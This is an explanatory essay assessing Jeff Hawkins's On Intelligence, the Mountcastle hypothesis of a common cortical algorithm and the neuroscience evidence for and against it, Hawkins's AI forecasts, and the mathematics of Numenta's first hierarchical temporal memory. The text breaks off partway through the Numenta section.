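# Claims to have found the cortex's algorithm: On Intelligence, Numenta and Vicarious

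## The idea that the neocortex runs one learning algorithm

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Perception, planning and, in people, language depend on it. Since 2004, several researchers and companies have claimed that they had found, or nearly found, the principles by which it learns, and that these would lead to machines with general intelligence. The main ones are Jeff Hawkins, Numenta and Vicarious. Hawkins, an engineer who designed handheld computers before he turned to brain theory, wrote *On Intelligence* (2004) and co-founded Numenta to build software based on his theory. Dileep George, another Numenta co-founder, went on to start Vicarious. They shared a premise from neuroscience that every part of the neocortex runs the same learning procedure, called the cortical algorithm, and that the parts do different work mainly because they receive different inputs.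 If this is right, anyone who worked out the procedure in one small patch would also have the procedure for vision, speech and reasoning.

The neocortex ("cortex" for short) is a sheet about 2 millimetres thick, with its neurons arranged in six layers. Anatomists divide it into areas, including the visual cortex at the back of the head, the auditory cortex at the sides, the motor cortex, and the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, which plays a large part in planning. Many neuroscientists also divide it much more finely into cortical columns, which are vertical blocks less than a millimetre wide that run through all six layers. According to *Columnar connectome*, the tens of thousands of neurons in a column are not identical, but they respond best to the same stimulus, which activates them together.

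### Mountcastle's hypothesis

Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, discovered cortical columns in the 1950s. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) reconstructs how he did it. Mountcastle lowered a fine electrode into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch and recorded from one cell after another. When the electrode went straight down, nearly every cell he recorded responded to the same kind of stimulus (a bent hair, pressure on the skin, a turning joint) on the same patch of the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the patch shifted gradually, and from the shifts he worked out that a column could be at most half a millimetre wide. Colleagues were so sceptical that his co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found vertical groupings in the visual cortex too, where neighbouring cells prefer edges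 at the same angle or input from the same eye, although these groups are curving slabs rather than pillars.

In 1978 Mountcastle extended the column from an observation about certain sensory areas to a theory of the whole cortex. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". He argued that the local circuit does a similar job everywhere, and that an area is visual because it receives input from the eyes. His evidence was largely anatomical. Researchers had counted about 110 neurons in a narrow core of tissue from any part of the cortex, and developing neurons everywhere migrate into position along the same kind of vertical scaffold. If he was right, understanding the local circuit in one place would mean understanding a great deal about all the others.

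Calling this shared function an algorithm was Hawkins's interpretation in *On Intelligence*, as Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out. Mountcastle's 1978 text refers only to a "qualitatively similar" processing function. His 1997 review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex*, is more cautious. It asserts a basic similarity only within each large grouping of columns, and allows cell types, wiring and even mode of processing to differ from one grouping to another. The companies therefore worked from a stronger hypothesis than the one Mountcastle defended in 1997. Haueis reports that most neuroscientists now dispute even the picture of a cortex built from uniform vertical units.

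### Rerouting vision into the auditory cortex

If cortical areas differ mainly in the input they receive, changing an area's input should change the area. Mriganka Sur and collaborators tested this in newborn ferrets, building on earlier work in hamsters. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how the experimenters destroyed part of the midbrain region where many optic fibres normally end, and cut the fibres that bring sound signals to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for the auditory cortex. Optic fibres then grew into the relay in place of the cut ones. The experimenters did not operate on the cortex itself, but the relay's ordinary connections now carried signals from the eyes to the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to receive sound.

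According to *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), patches of auditory cortex in the grown ferrets responded to edges at particular angles, arranged in a map like the one in normal visual cortex. The sideways connections between cells had also come to resemble those of visual cortex. In a follow-up, the experimenters rewired one hemisphere and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could still identify a light on the affected side after the experimenters had destroyed the normal visual relay. When the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals lost that ability but still responded to sound, so they had been using the new visual activity to identify the light.

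The experiment supports a common algorithm for the early stages of the senses, but extending it to planning and language is an extrapolation. The behavioural test required the ferrets only to detect a light, which does not need a map of edge angles, so it leaves open whether they used the most striking feature of the rewired cortex. Vision and hearing are also an easy pair to swap, because both primary areas receive input from the thalamus in layer 4, amplify it through local excitation and sharpen it through inhibition. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, add that the rewired cortex kept some of its auditory properties and gave imperfect vision, and that in the decade after Sur's experiments nobody seemed to have published a successful rerouting into a really different area such as prefrontal cortex. The species is a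 further complication. *Reorganization of the Connectivity of Cortical Field DZ in Congenitally Deaf Cat* notes that in ferrets, though not in cats or monkeys, the primary auditory cortex normally receives some direct connections from visual areas. Sur's group concluded only that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

### Visual cortex in blind people

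Blindness from early life provides a natural version of the same test and extends it to language. Brain scans show activity in the visual cortex of blind people while they read Braille, listen to complex sounds or do verbal tasks. Because this activity might not contribute to the tasks, researchers have also used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which briefly disrupts a patch of cortex with magnetic pulses through the skull. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that pulses over the visual cortex made people blind from early life worse at identifying Braille, locating sounds and remembering words, but did not change sighted people's scores. One blind woman, an expert Braille reader, lost the ability to read it after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

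This seems to be better evidence than the ferret experiments, because remembering words is very different from seeing. Makin and Krakauer dispute this interpretation. In the best-known Braille experiment, pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the brain's own touch area for the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping to process touch. The effects of repeated pulses also spread beyond their target. Makin and Krakauer argue that most of the activity lies in higher visual areas that also respond to touch and sound in sighted people, and that these areas keep their specialities. For example, an area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people to hands explored by touch. Their strongest evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts. Even children as old as 12 could see something immediately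 after surgery and experienced a standard visual illusion, which would be strange if touch or language had taken over their visual cortex.

The dispute is not settled. Silson, Gouws, Legge and colleagues (*Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*) studied a man with long-standing low vision whose visual cortex responded when he touched Braille. Using TMS, they found that the responding regions played no causal part in telling the characters apart. This supports Makin and Krakauer, but it comes from a single patient who was not fully blind. Evidence against their view comes from Meredith and Allman (*Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, 2012), who recorded from 132 neurons in three ferrets with early hearing damage. In the core auditory cortex, 72% of neurons responded to touch, compared with 1% in hearing animals. That difference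 is hard to explain as the strengthening of an existing response, though the count would miss inputs too weak to make a neuron fire.

Even if Makin and Krakauer are right that an area cannot take on an entirely new job, Mountcastle's idea could still be true. A defender of the common algorithm could reply that long-range connections, largely fixed by genes, determine each area's job, while the algorithm inside each area is the same. The blindness studies then do little to settle the question, because an area could carry on its old speciality with a new sense whether the cortex runs one algorithm or many specialised ones.

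### The case for many operations

Marcus and colleagues offer more direct evidence by listing differences between the circuits of cortical areas that share the common six-layer plan. Layer 4, the main entry point for sensory input, is missing or faint in motor cortex. About three quarters of the inhibitory neurons they compare in primary visual cortex contain the protein parvalbumin, while a different type is the most numerous in prefrontal cortex. Prefrontal cells have up to 23 times as many spines, the small outgrowths on which they receive input, as cells in primary visual cortex. The dominant connections in motor cortex run down from layer 2 to layer 5, while sensory areas have prominent connections running upwards. Some synapses in frontal cortex strengthen briefly with repeated use, whereas most excitatory cortical synapses weaken. This strengthening may help frontal neurons stay active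 after a stimulus has gone.

In "The atoms of neural computation", a 2014 article in *Science*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his co-authors Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean used such findings to propose that the cortex may instead hold a varied set of elementary operations, like the instruction set of a microprocessor, with different mixtures in different areas. Their candidates include recognising patterns through a hierarchy of features, holding an item in working memory, routing information from one area to another, putting events in sequence, and variable binding. Variable binding means temporarily tying a placeholder to a particular content, as when a listener takes "dog" to be the subject of one sentence and "cat" to be the subject of the next. A circuit that is good at recognising patterns need not be good at this. Marcus and his colleagues also observed that forty years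 of searching had produced no consensus on what the single cortical computation might be.

Marcus and colleagues call their list of operations a preliminary guess. It makes it plausible that the cortex performs many different operations, but doesn't show that it does. Even if it does, it could still run one learning algorithm, because a learning algorithm is a rule for changing connections, and one rule can produce many operations when it works on different inputs. Marcus and colleagues themselves mention an artificial network, the Neural Turing Machine, that seemed to acquire something like variable binding through training alone. But they suggest that the rules for changing connections may also vary by area. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes a cortex that starts as an undifferentiated layered sheet and then acquires its regions under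 genetic control, with neural activity partly directing the finer structures. It remains unclear how much regions can differ before saying they run "the same algorithm" no longer rules anything out.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that a common algorithm exists often comes with two others: that a particular person or company has found the algorithm, and that a machine running it would have general capability.

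Evidence that an algorithm exists does little to identify it. The ferret results are compatible with many learning procedures, so a proposed algorithm needs support from its own predictions. Hawkins and his colleagues wrote in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (2017) that Mountcastle's hypothesis remained controversial partly because nobody had identified what a column does, and partly because it is hard to imagine one function that would serve all of perception and thought.

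The claim about machines could fail even if the neuroscience were right. The cortex depends on the thalamus for routing, on the hippocampus for storing and retrieving memories, and on the basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures, for selecting actions. Its algorithm might also need the brain's size, the inherited wiring between its areas, or years of experience in a body. Conversely, a company could be wrong about the brain and still write an excellent program, in which case the program's test scores would not be evidence about the cortex.

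### Deep learning and credit assignment

The systems that now dominate artificial intelligence come from deep learning, which needs no theory of the cortex. An artificial neural network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Training usually begins with random weights. The network receives an example, such as a photograph, and produces an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. A formula then calculates the error, a single number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The training program changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this process over a very large number of examples. Language models learn in much the same way, with the next piece of text as the right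 answer.

The difficulty is working out which internal connections caused an error and should change, a problem called credit assignment. A weight in the bottom layer affects the output only through everything above it, and a large network has billions of weights. Backpropagation solves this with the chain rule of calculus. It starts at the output, calculates how much the error E would change if each unit in the top layer were slightly more active, uses those values to calculate the same for the layer below, and continues down to the input. One backward pass gives the slope ∂E/∂w for every weight w, and each weight then moves by −η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. Every part of the network therefore adjusts to the same final error. It is an open question whether the cortex does anything equivalent, because standard backpropagation sends error signals back through the same connection strengths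 that carried the input forward, and synapses mostly transmit in one direction. The cortex-inspired systems largely relied on other learning methods, such as training one level at a time or changing a connection according to the activity of the cells it joins.

The standards for judging these claims are general capability and competitiveness. A system has general capability if it can do many unrelated tasks competently without being redesigned for each one. It is competitive if it matches the best available methods on tasks that people outside the project chose or care about, so winning a test its own developers designed is not enough by itself. As of late 2026, a single leading deep-learning model can write and repair software over hours of work, solve research-level mathematics problems and converse on almost any subject.

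## On Intelligence and the forecasts Jeff Hawkins made

In 1979 Hawkins, a young engineer at Intel, read an article by Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Crick complained that neuroscience had a great deal of data but no "broad framework of ideas", and Hawkins decided to find one. Intel refused his request to fund a brain research group. MIT, where researchers in artificial intelligence saw no need to study real brains, rejected his application in 1981. He later enrolled at Berkeley, but according to tianpan.co's *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026), a retrospective for software engineers, nobody there was prepared to supervise a thesis on a general theory of the neocortex. He went back to industry, grew rich from handheld computers, and in 2002 opened his own research centre, the Redwood Neuroscience Institute. *On Intelligence*, which he wrote with the science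 journalist Sandra Blakeslee, came out in 2004. It contains a theory of the cortex, eleven predictions for neuroscientists to test, and several forecasts about machines.

### How the memory-prediction framework works

Hawkins's theory, which he calls the memory-prediction framework, begins with an argument about speed. Neurons are so slow that in the half second a person needs to recognise a cat, a signal can cross only about a hundred of them in a row. Hawkins and Blakeslee argue in *On Intelligence* that no computer could solve such a problem in a hundred steps, however many processors worked in parallel, so the brain must be retrieving the answer from memory. On this view, when a person catches a ball, the sight of it brings back a stored sequence of muscle commands, which the brain adjusts as it plays out, without solving equations for the ball's flight.

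Language models have since weakened this argument. The ones that tianpan.co compares with the theory pass their input through about 96 successive layers to produce the next piece of text. Each layer involves several operations, so the total is hundreds of successive steps rather than millions. Hawkins could reply that the network's weights are a kind of memory. That seems fair, but then the difference between retrieving and computing no longer separates brains from computers.

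The rest of the framework doesn't depend on the speed argument. Hawkins lists four properties of cortical memory. It stores sequences, which is why people can say the alphabet forwards but struggle to say it backwards. It is auto-associative, meaning that part of a pattern brings back the whole. For example, a parent who sees a child's shoes under a curtain pictures the child. It stores patterns in an invariant form, which stays the same when the details change. A friend's face casts a different image on the eye at every distance and angle, but we still recognise it. The artificial auto-associative memories of the time could complete half a stored picture of a face, but they couldn't recognise the same picture shifted five pixels to the left. Finally, cortical memory is a hierarchy, with small details at the bottom and large, slow-changing things at the top.

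Hawkins took Mountcastle's idea literally and proposed that every region in this hierarchy does the same job. A region receives a stream of patterns from the regions below and learns which ones tend to occur together in time. When it recognises a sequence, it sends a steady signal, which Hawkins calls a "name", to the region above for as long as the sequence lasts. The region above receives names instead of raw details and learns sequences of names. Activity therefore changes more slowly at each step up. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, it changes with every jump of the eyes, about three times a second, while some cells in a face area stay active as long as a face is in view. Invariance builds up this way at every level, so the theory needs no special region to produce it.

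Signals also travel downwards as predictions. Hawkins uses "prediction" to mean that the neurons involved in sensing something become active before the input arrives. His main illustration is a thought experiment in which someone secretly alters a person's front door, for example by moving the knob an inch. The owner notices within seconds. The brain could not do this by checking a list of the door's properties one at a time, as a programmer might suggest, because the list would be endless and neurons are too slow to run through it.

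In the framework, high regions have already recognised the sequence of coming home, and they send down a prediction that the door comes next. Each lower region uses its own sensory input to make the prediction more specific. Visual areas predict certain edges and colours, and touch areas predict a knob of a certain shape at a certain moment. If the input matches, the person walks in without thinking about it. If the knob is missing, the mismatch travels up the hierarchy until it reaches a region that can interpret it, which then sends new predictions back down. Something completely new should travel all the way to the hippocampus. With practice, sequences move to lower regions. Someone learning to read uses higher regions to recognise single letters. Once the reader is fluent, lower regions recognise the letters and the higher ones can process words.

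The theory treats movement in much the same way. Hawkins proposes that the cortex predicts seeing the arm move, and that this prediction causes the commands that make it come true. He also defines understanding as the ability to predict, regardless of outward behaviour. He applies this definition to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese about a story by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Hawkins agrees with Searle that the room as described does not understand Chinese. But if it contained a memory system that could predict the next Chinese characters and what would happen next in the story, he would say "with confidence" that the room understood Chinese.

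Several of these ideas already existed, and Hawkins names David Mumford, Rajesh Rao and Stephen Grossberg among the scientists who had written about feedback and prediction. He claimed to have put the ideas together, but he did not demonstrate that the resulting system could learn. The book relies on Hebbian learning, in which connections between cells that are active together grow stronger. It has no simulation showing that this rule, applied at every level of a large hierarchy, would find useful sequences. The last chapter's recipe for an intelligent machine is to connect some sensors to a hierarchical memory that works like the cortex and then train it, which does not solve the problem of credit assignment.

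### Tests of the theory in the brain

The eleven predictions at the end of the book are more precise than its main chapters, but some are much more informative than others. The first is that every area of cortex should contain cells that become active in anticipation of an event. Hawkins and Blakeslee already had a private report of such cells in the auditory cortex of rats. The eleventh is that invariant representations exist in every area, which they said most researchers already believed. The riskier predictions concern particular cells. Some cells in layers 2 and 3 should hold the "name" of a sequence and take their input mainly from layer 6 of the region above. Others in those layers should respond to an unexpected input and stay silent when the same input is expected. Hawkins believed both predictions were new.

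Later experiments support the general idea of anticipation. In *Learned spatiotemporal sequence recognition and prediction in primary visual cortex* (2014), Jeffrey Gavornik and Mark Bear showed mice the same short sequence of striped patterns over several days. When they left one pattern out, the animals' V1, the lowest visual area of the cortex, responded at that moment much as if the pattern had appeared. This is close to what the first prediction requires.

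The evidence on surprise is more mixed. In *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* (2024), Furutachi, Franklin and colleagues trained mice to expect particular images, then showed them an unexpected one. Cells in layers 2 and 3 of V1 responded more strongly, which fits Hawkins's choice of layers. But the increase was largest in the cells already tuned to the image, so surprise had amplified the ordinary response to it. Hawkins had predicted a separate class of cells that would fire for surprises and otherwise stay quiet.

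A second experiment counts more directly against Hawkins. Many apparent surprise signals can be explained by cells tiring when the same image repeats, which makes any new image get a stronger response whether or not the animal expected it. *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex* (2024), a preprint by Westerberg and colleagues on mice and monkeys, reduced this problem. In this kind of test, the animals repeatedly see three copies of one image followed by a different one, until they expect the change. The experimenters then occasionally show four identical images, so that the fourth is unexpected but not new. Early visual areas showed little response to the surprise, and the surprise signals appeared mainly in higher areas. On Hawkins's theory, the animals should have had an exact expectation of what would appear and when, so the mismatch signal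 should have begun near V1 and travelled upwards.

The ninth prediction mattered most to Hawkins. He argued that a neuron must be able to detect a few inputs arriving together on one thin branch, because otherwise it could not learn many separate patterns. He wrote that it would be difficult to keep the theory intact if neurons did not work this way. Evidence for the prediction already existed in 2004, and later recordings of small electrical spikes within single branches have strengthened it. It is less certain how far neurons in a behaving animal use this ability to recognise patterns.

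Hawkins's broad claims about neuroscience have therefore held up reasonably well, but his distinctive ones have little support. Expectations affect activity even in early sensory cortex, at least under some conditions. But other theories of a predictive brain, including the ones Hawkins credits, imply this too. The name cells and their special wiring would have set his theory apart, but they are still hypothetical. Hawkins also allowed that some of the eleven predictions could fail without the theory being wrong, since the cortex might do the same job in another way. That is sensible for a preliminary framework, but it makes the framework hard to refute.

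### What reviewers made of the book

The reviews that the publisher chose to quote were friendly. Macmillan's page for *On Intelligence* quotes the engineer Igor Aleksander, who wrote in *Nature* that Hawkins makes "an appealing case" for a kind of analysis likely to clarify how the brain works and to give artificial intelligence "a new grounding". Publishers Weekly, a trade magazine, said he explained his theory carefully and offered "radical options for future researchers". A reader's review at Fourmilab said that criticising artificial intelligence had become like "hunting cows with a bazooka", which suggests how low the field's reputation had sunk. Hawkins's attack on existing methods was therefore fairly safe in 2004, and his optimism about what would replace them was bolder.

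### What Hawkins forecast in 2004

The closing chapter of *On Intelligence* is more cautious about dates than Hawkins's reputation might suggest. Hawkins and Blakeslee write that if enough people worked on the problem, there might be "useful prototypes and cortical simulations within just a few years". Hawkins hoped that intelligent machines would be "one of the hottest areas of technology and science" within ten years, but he was reluctant to be more specific because he knew how easily people underestimate the time needed. The epilogue omits the "I hope" and states that "the Intels and Microsofts of a new industry built on hierarchical memories" would start up within ten years.

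Hawkins knew that he was more optimistic than most cortex researchers. At neuroscience conferences he liked to ask how long it would take to get a working theory of the cortex. About 5% said five to ten years, and most of the others were split between ten to fifty years and fifty to two hundred. Hawkins sided with the optimists, and said his confidence came mostly from how long he had worked on the problem. Yet he had misjudged the timing before. When he took his first proposal to Intel, Ted Hoff, its chief scientist, told him that nobody would work out the brain in the foreseeable future. Twenty-five years later Hawkins conceded that Hoff had been right.

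For the first applications, Hawkins chose three problems that conventional artificial intelligence had failed to solve: understanding speech, describing what a camera sees, and driving a car. He presented these as plausible, not certain. He thought cortex-like memories could improve speech recognition in the near term, but that a machine that understood language as well as a person might be many years away. Further ahead, he imagined machines with senses that people lack. One would learn to forecast the weather from patterns in readings from stations across a continent. Another might work out how proteins fold. He also expected machines that surpass people in physics and mathematics to be "far easier" to build than the walking, talking robots of fiction.

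Hawkins saw two hardware problems, capacity and wiring. He estimated that the cortex has 32 trillion synapses, which at two bits each would take 8 trillion bytes to store, or about eighty of the personal-computer hard drives then on sale. Wiring seemed harder, because a single cortical neuron may connect to five or ten thousand others and a chip has room for only a few layers of wires. He proposed sharing the wires, as a telephone network does, since electrical signals travel much faster than nerve impulses.

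Hawkins was much less guarded in *Jeff Hawkins, Innovator*, an interview that internetnews.com published the same week as the book. "I know how to build this stuff," he said. He said that a graduate student at his institute had a working version, that people could download the code, and that the remaining work was mostly practical engineering. "I think 10 years from now this will be huge industry, going gangbusters," he said.

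### The later forecasts

Ten years later, at a conference in San Mateo in December 2014, Hawkins gave a new date. 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim*, which draws on a report in the trade newspaper EE Times, quotes him as saying, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe." The blog took this to mean that Numenta would produce the first computers able to think and reason. The quotation is less clear, because just before it Hawkins was talking about understanding the principles of the neocortex and said there was still much to learn about the biology. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who spoke at the same event, took "this" to mean reverse engineering the cortex. The title of his *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* puts those words directly before the quotation. His reading is more charitable and probably correct.

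In June 2017 Hawkins extended his timeline. His IEEE Spectrum article *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex* forecast that brain research and artificial intelligence would combine over the next 20 years to "usher in a new epoch of intelligent machines".

He also forecast, in the book's prologue, that simple neural networks would do no better than conventional programs unless researchers first understood what the brain does. By 2014 deep learning was overtaking other approaches, and he applied much the same argument to it. The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* reports him as claiming that the methods of Google, Microsoft and Facebook could not provide a framework for general intelligence, because they lacked the brain's architecture for taking in and retaining data. He doesn't seem to have softened his view much since. His 2021 book, *A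 Thousand Brains*, opens its part on machine intelligence with a chapter called "Why There Is No 'I' in AI".

| Date | Forecast | Horizon | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 (book) | Useful prototypes and cortical simulations, if enough people work on them | "A few years" | Partly met: prototypes appeared, but none became competitive |
| 2004 (book) | Intelligent machines are among the hottest areas of technology | 2014 | Met roughly on time, because of deep learning |
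| 2004 (book) | Founding of the "Intels and Microsofts" of an industry built on hierarchical memories | 2014 | Not met: the giants of the new industry use deep learning |
| 2004 (interview) | Machines built on his theory are a "huge industry" | 2014 | Not met |
| 2004 (book) | Cortex-like memories improve speech recognition | "Near term" | Speech recognition improved greatly, by another method |
| 2004 (book) | Machines surpass people in mathematics and physics more easily than engineers build humanlike robots | "Next few decades" | Looks right so far, by another method |
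| 2014 (The Register's report) | Deep learning cannot provide a framework for general intelligence | None given | Contradicted, if general capability is the test |
| December 2014 | "Finish this off" | End of 2019 | Not met on either reading |
| June 2017 | Brain research and artificial intelligence jointly produce a new epoch of intelligent machines | 2037 | Open: the machines came first, without the brain theory |

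### Right about the machines, wrong about the cause

The table gives two different impressions of Hawkins as a forecaster. In 2004, *On Intelligence* was a good guide to what computers would be able to do. Software now transcribes and answers ordinary speech and describes photographs, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, though not on every road or in all weather. The more exotic examples hold up too. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with near-experimental accuracy in 2020, and forecasting systems trained on past weather now rival the physics simulations that Hawkins called "dumb". Computers also became good at mathematics before they became good at housework, which few people in 2004 would have guessed.

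His hardware estimates were also decent. Eight trillion bytes now fit on one hard drive, and current systems run on ordinary silicon with shared wires, so the wiring problem was solved more or less as he expected. He left out the enormous amount of arithmetic that training needs, which turned out to cost much more than storage.

But these forecasts were supposed to follow from a theory. The book says that the cortical principles are needed to build such machines, yet every success came from deep learning. The successes therefore can't count as evidence for the memory-prediction framework, and if anything they count against the claim that its principles are necessary.

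One defence of Hawkins is that deep learning succeeded by becoming more like his theory. He had made prediction the basis of intelligence, and language models learn by predicting what comes next in a sequence. His book found that the neural networks of the 1980s lacked a sense of time, feedback, and a hierarchical structure like that of the cortex. A retrospective on tianpan.co argues that the field has since supplied time and hierarchy, but that constant feedback from high-level expectations to low-level perception is still mostly missing. It attributes some of the confident errors of language models to this gap. It concludes that Hawkins was right about what the brain does and almost certainly wrong about how to engineer a machine to do it.

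That seems generous on hierarchy, since a stack of identical layers is very different from the regions Hawkins described. Nothing in this account suggests that the developers of language models took the idea of prediction from him, either. Predicting the next word was an established technique in speech recognition by 2004. *On Intelligence* mentions software that used the probabilities of word transitions, calls it "a very simple form of prediction", and says the systems were still dumb. Hawkins saw that prediction was important, but he didn't expect so much to come from training a large general-purpose network on it.

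Hawkins could still deny that the new systems are intelligent, because his definition concerns the internal model and not the behaviour. His passage on the Chinese Room makes that difficult, because a language model predicts the next characters and can continue the story, which is nearly the test he set. He would have to insist on the words "similar memory system" and argue that the language model's memory is of the wrong kind. That position is coherent, but it would turn a forecast about what machines could do into a dispute over whether to call it intelligence.

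Hawkins's forecast about safety also assumed that machines would become intelligent by copying the cortex. He wrote that intelligent machines would be among the least dangerous technologies ever developed, and in 2014 he was still telling audiences that people who worried about them were wrong. He reasoned that ambition and fear belong to older parts of the brain, so a machine that copied only the cortex would have neither. Whether or not that holds for such a machine, the argument doesn't carry over to systems trained on human writing, which is full of human goals, and then rewarded for completing tasks.

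### Why Hawkins thought progress was slow

In 2004 Hawkins said his timetable depended on how quickly he could get people to work on the idea. By 2014 he was complaining that they hadn't, and he told The Register he was surprised and disappointed that so few people thought intelligent machines required an understanding of the brain. He also thought the field had gone wrong fifty years earlier, when researchers simplified vision to recognising still images. Eyes and objects are always moving, so in his view this left out the most important part. The internet companies then had vast stores of data that suited the existing methods, and they refined those methods.

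Other researchers quoted in the same article agreed with part of this. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, thought Hawkins's attention to how things unfold over time was very important and expected more of it as the field moved from still images to video and from phrases to whole sentences. Andrew Ng said most deep-learning researchers also wanted to learn from sequences but hadn't yet found a way they were happy with. They later did, and Hawkins was ahead of much of the field on this point.

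The disagreement was about method. Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer whom Google had recently hired, had argued in a talk the year before that researchers should start with something that works, make it more like the brain, and keep the changes that help. He told The Register that Hawkins had "great insights about the types of computation the brain must be doing" but that his algorithms had so far been "disappointing". Hinton's approach did better in the following years. Work on still images, which Hawkins considered a dead end, helped establish the methods that researchers later extended to sequences.

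A shortage of people is a weak explanation for Hawkins's missed 2014 dates. He had money, a research institute and, from 2005, a company, and he had described the remaining work as engineering. Researchers tend to move towards whatever is producing results, so slow progress was probably part of the reason so few joined him. His explanation would be stronger if the field had ignored early software that did well on problems other people cared about.

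## Numenta's first system: a hierarchy of Bayesian nodes

Numenta was the first serious attempt to turn Hawkins's theory into working software. Hawkins founded it in March 2005 with Donna Dubinsky, his business partner at the handheld-computer firms Palm and Handspring, and Dileep George, a Stanford doctoral student. Singer (2005) reported in *Palm/Handspring Creators Venture Into The Brain* that George would be the principal engineer.

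Hawkins claimed that Numenta could tackle problems nobody else knew how to solve, including robotics, understanding language and general machine vision, according to CRN's *Palm Founders Start Artificial Intelligence Company*. The Kurzweil Library's *A New Company to Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2005) describes a much more modest launch demonstration, a program that could identify a line drawing of a dog. Possible first commercial uses were speech recognition for telephone customer service and cameras for quality control in factories.

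George realised that he could give the memory-prediction framework a mathematical basis by restating it in terms of Bayesian probability, which combines new evidence with prior expectations. He and Hawkins called the result hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM. Numenta later reused the name for a very different system, so this one is best called the first HTM. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) gives its fullest mathematical description.

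### How a node learns

The first HTM is a tree of units called nodes. In a network for images, each node at the bottom receives a small patch of the picture, perhaps 4 pixels by 4. Each node above combines the outputs of several nodes below, and a single node at the top identifies the object. All the nodes below the top learn in the same way, in line with the idea of a common cortical algorithm.

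A node first stores the patterns that occur in its input, which George and Hawkins call coincidences because their parts occur together. It then puts coincidences that tend to follow one another into the same temporal group. Each group is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The node groups patterns this way because objects usually move or change gradually, so two patterns that appear in quick succession probably come from the same object, even if they look different.

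A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a node receives a patch of 4 × 4 pixels containing a black vertical bar one pixel wide. The bar can be in any of four columns, which gives four coincidences, c1 to c4. A horizontal bar in each of the four rows gives four more, c5 to c8. The vertical bars in columns 1 and 2 have no black pixels in common, so they differ in 8 of the 16 pixels. But a vertical bar and a horizontal bar share one black pixel, so they differ in only 6. A program that compared pixels would therefore rate a vertical bar as more similar to a horizontal bar than to the same vertical bar moved one column to the right.

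Now suppose the training film shows the vertical bar moving from left to right, then cuts to the horizontal bar moving from top to bottom. The node counts the steps c1→c2, c2→c3 and c3→c4, then c5→c6, c6→c7 and c7→c8, and ignores the cut. In the version in Maltoni's *Pattern Recognition by Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2011), the node also counts each step in reverse, so that the direction of movement doesn't matter. After c2, the next pattern is then c1 or c3, with probability ½ each. No step connects the vertical bars with the horizontal ones, so the clustering program puts c1 to c4 in one group and c5 to c8 in another, without being told which patterns are vertical bars.

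To recognise a new patch, the node first compares it with every coincidence. The match with coincidence i is

y(i) = exp(−dᵢ/σ²),

where dᵢ is the number of pixels that differ (for black-and-white images) and σ sets how much difference the node tolerates. The score of each group j is then

score(gⱼ) = Σᵢ y(i) · P(cᵢ | gⱼ),

where P(cᵢ | gⱼ) is how often the coincidence occurs within the group, here ¼ for each bar. Suppose the patch shows a vertical bar in column 2 with one pixel missing, and σ is 1. It differs from c2 by one pixel, which gives a match of about 0.37, and from every other coincidence by five or seven pixels, which gives 0.007 or less. The vertical group scores about 0.093 and the horizontal group about 0.005, or 95% and 5% of the total. The node passes only the group scores upwards, so the node above gets "probably a vertical bar" without its exact position.

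At higher levels, a coincidence is a list containing one group from each node below. For a large letter L spread over four patches, the list might be a vertical bar at the top left, a blank at the top right, a corner at the bottom left and a horizontal bar at the bottom right. The program multiplies the four groups' scores. In an example of Maltoni's with four lower nodes, the product is 0.23 × 0.18 × 0.90 × 0.10, or about 0.0037. If the L moves by one pixel, the same four groups will usually still score highest, so the higher node receives nearly the same input.

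Training proceeds one level at a time from the bottom up, and only the top node uses labels such as "dog". If the network misclassifies a dog as a cat, the lower nodes don't change in response. The first HTM therefore avoids the credit assignment problem, but it can't adjust its lower levels to suit the task.

### Beliefs that move up and down

The calculation above is for a single image. George and Hawkins's full equations also use the images that came before. At time t, the support for coincidence i as part of chain j is

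αₜ(i, j) = yₜ(i) · Σₖ P(cᵢ | cₖ, gⱼ) · αₜ₋₁(k, j).

The first factor is how well the current input matches the coincidence. The sum is how likely the chain was to reach that coincidence, given the previous moment. If the vertical bar was in column 1 a moment ago, a smudge that might be a vertical bar in column 2 gets extra support. Adding up α over all the coincidences in a chain gives the score the node sends upwards. Because each step uses only the totals from the previous step, the program doesn't have to list every possible history of the input.

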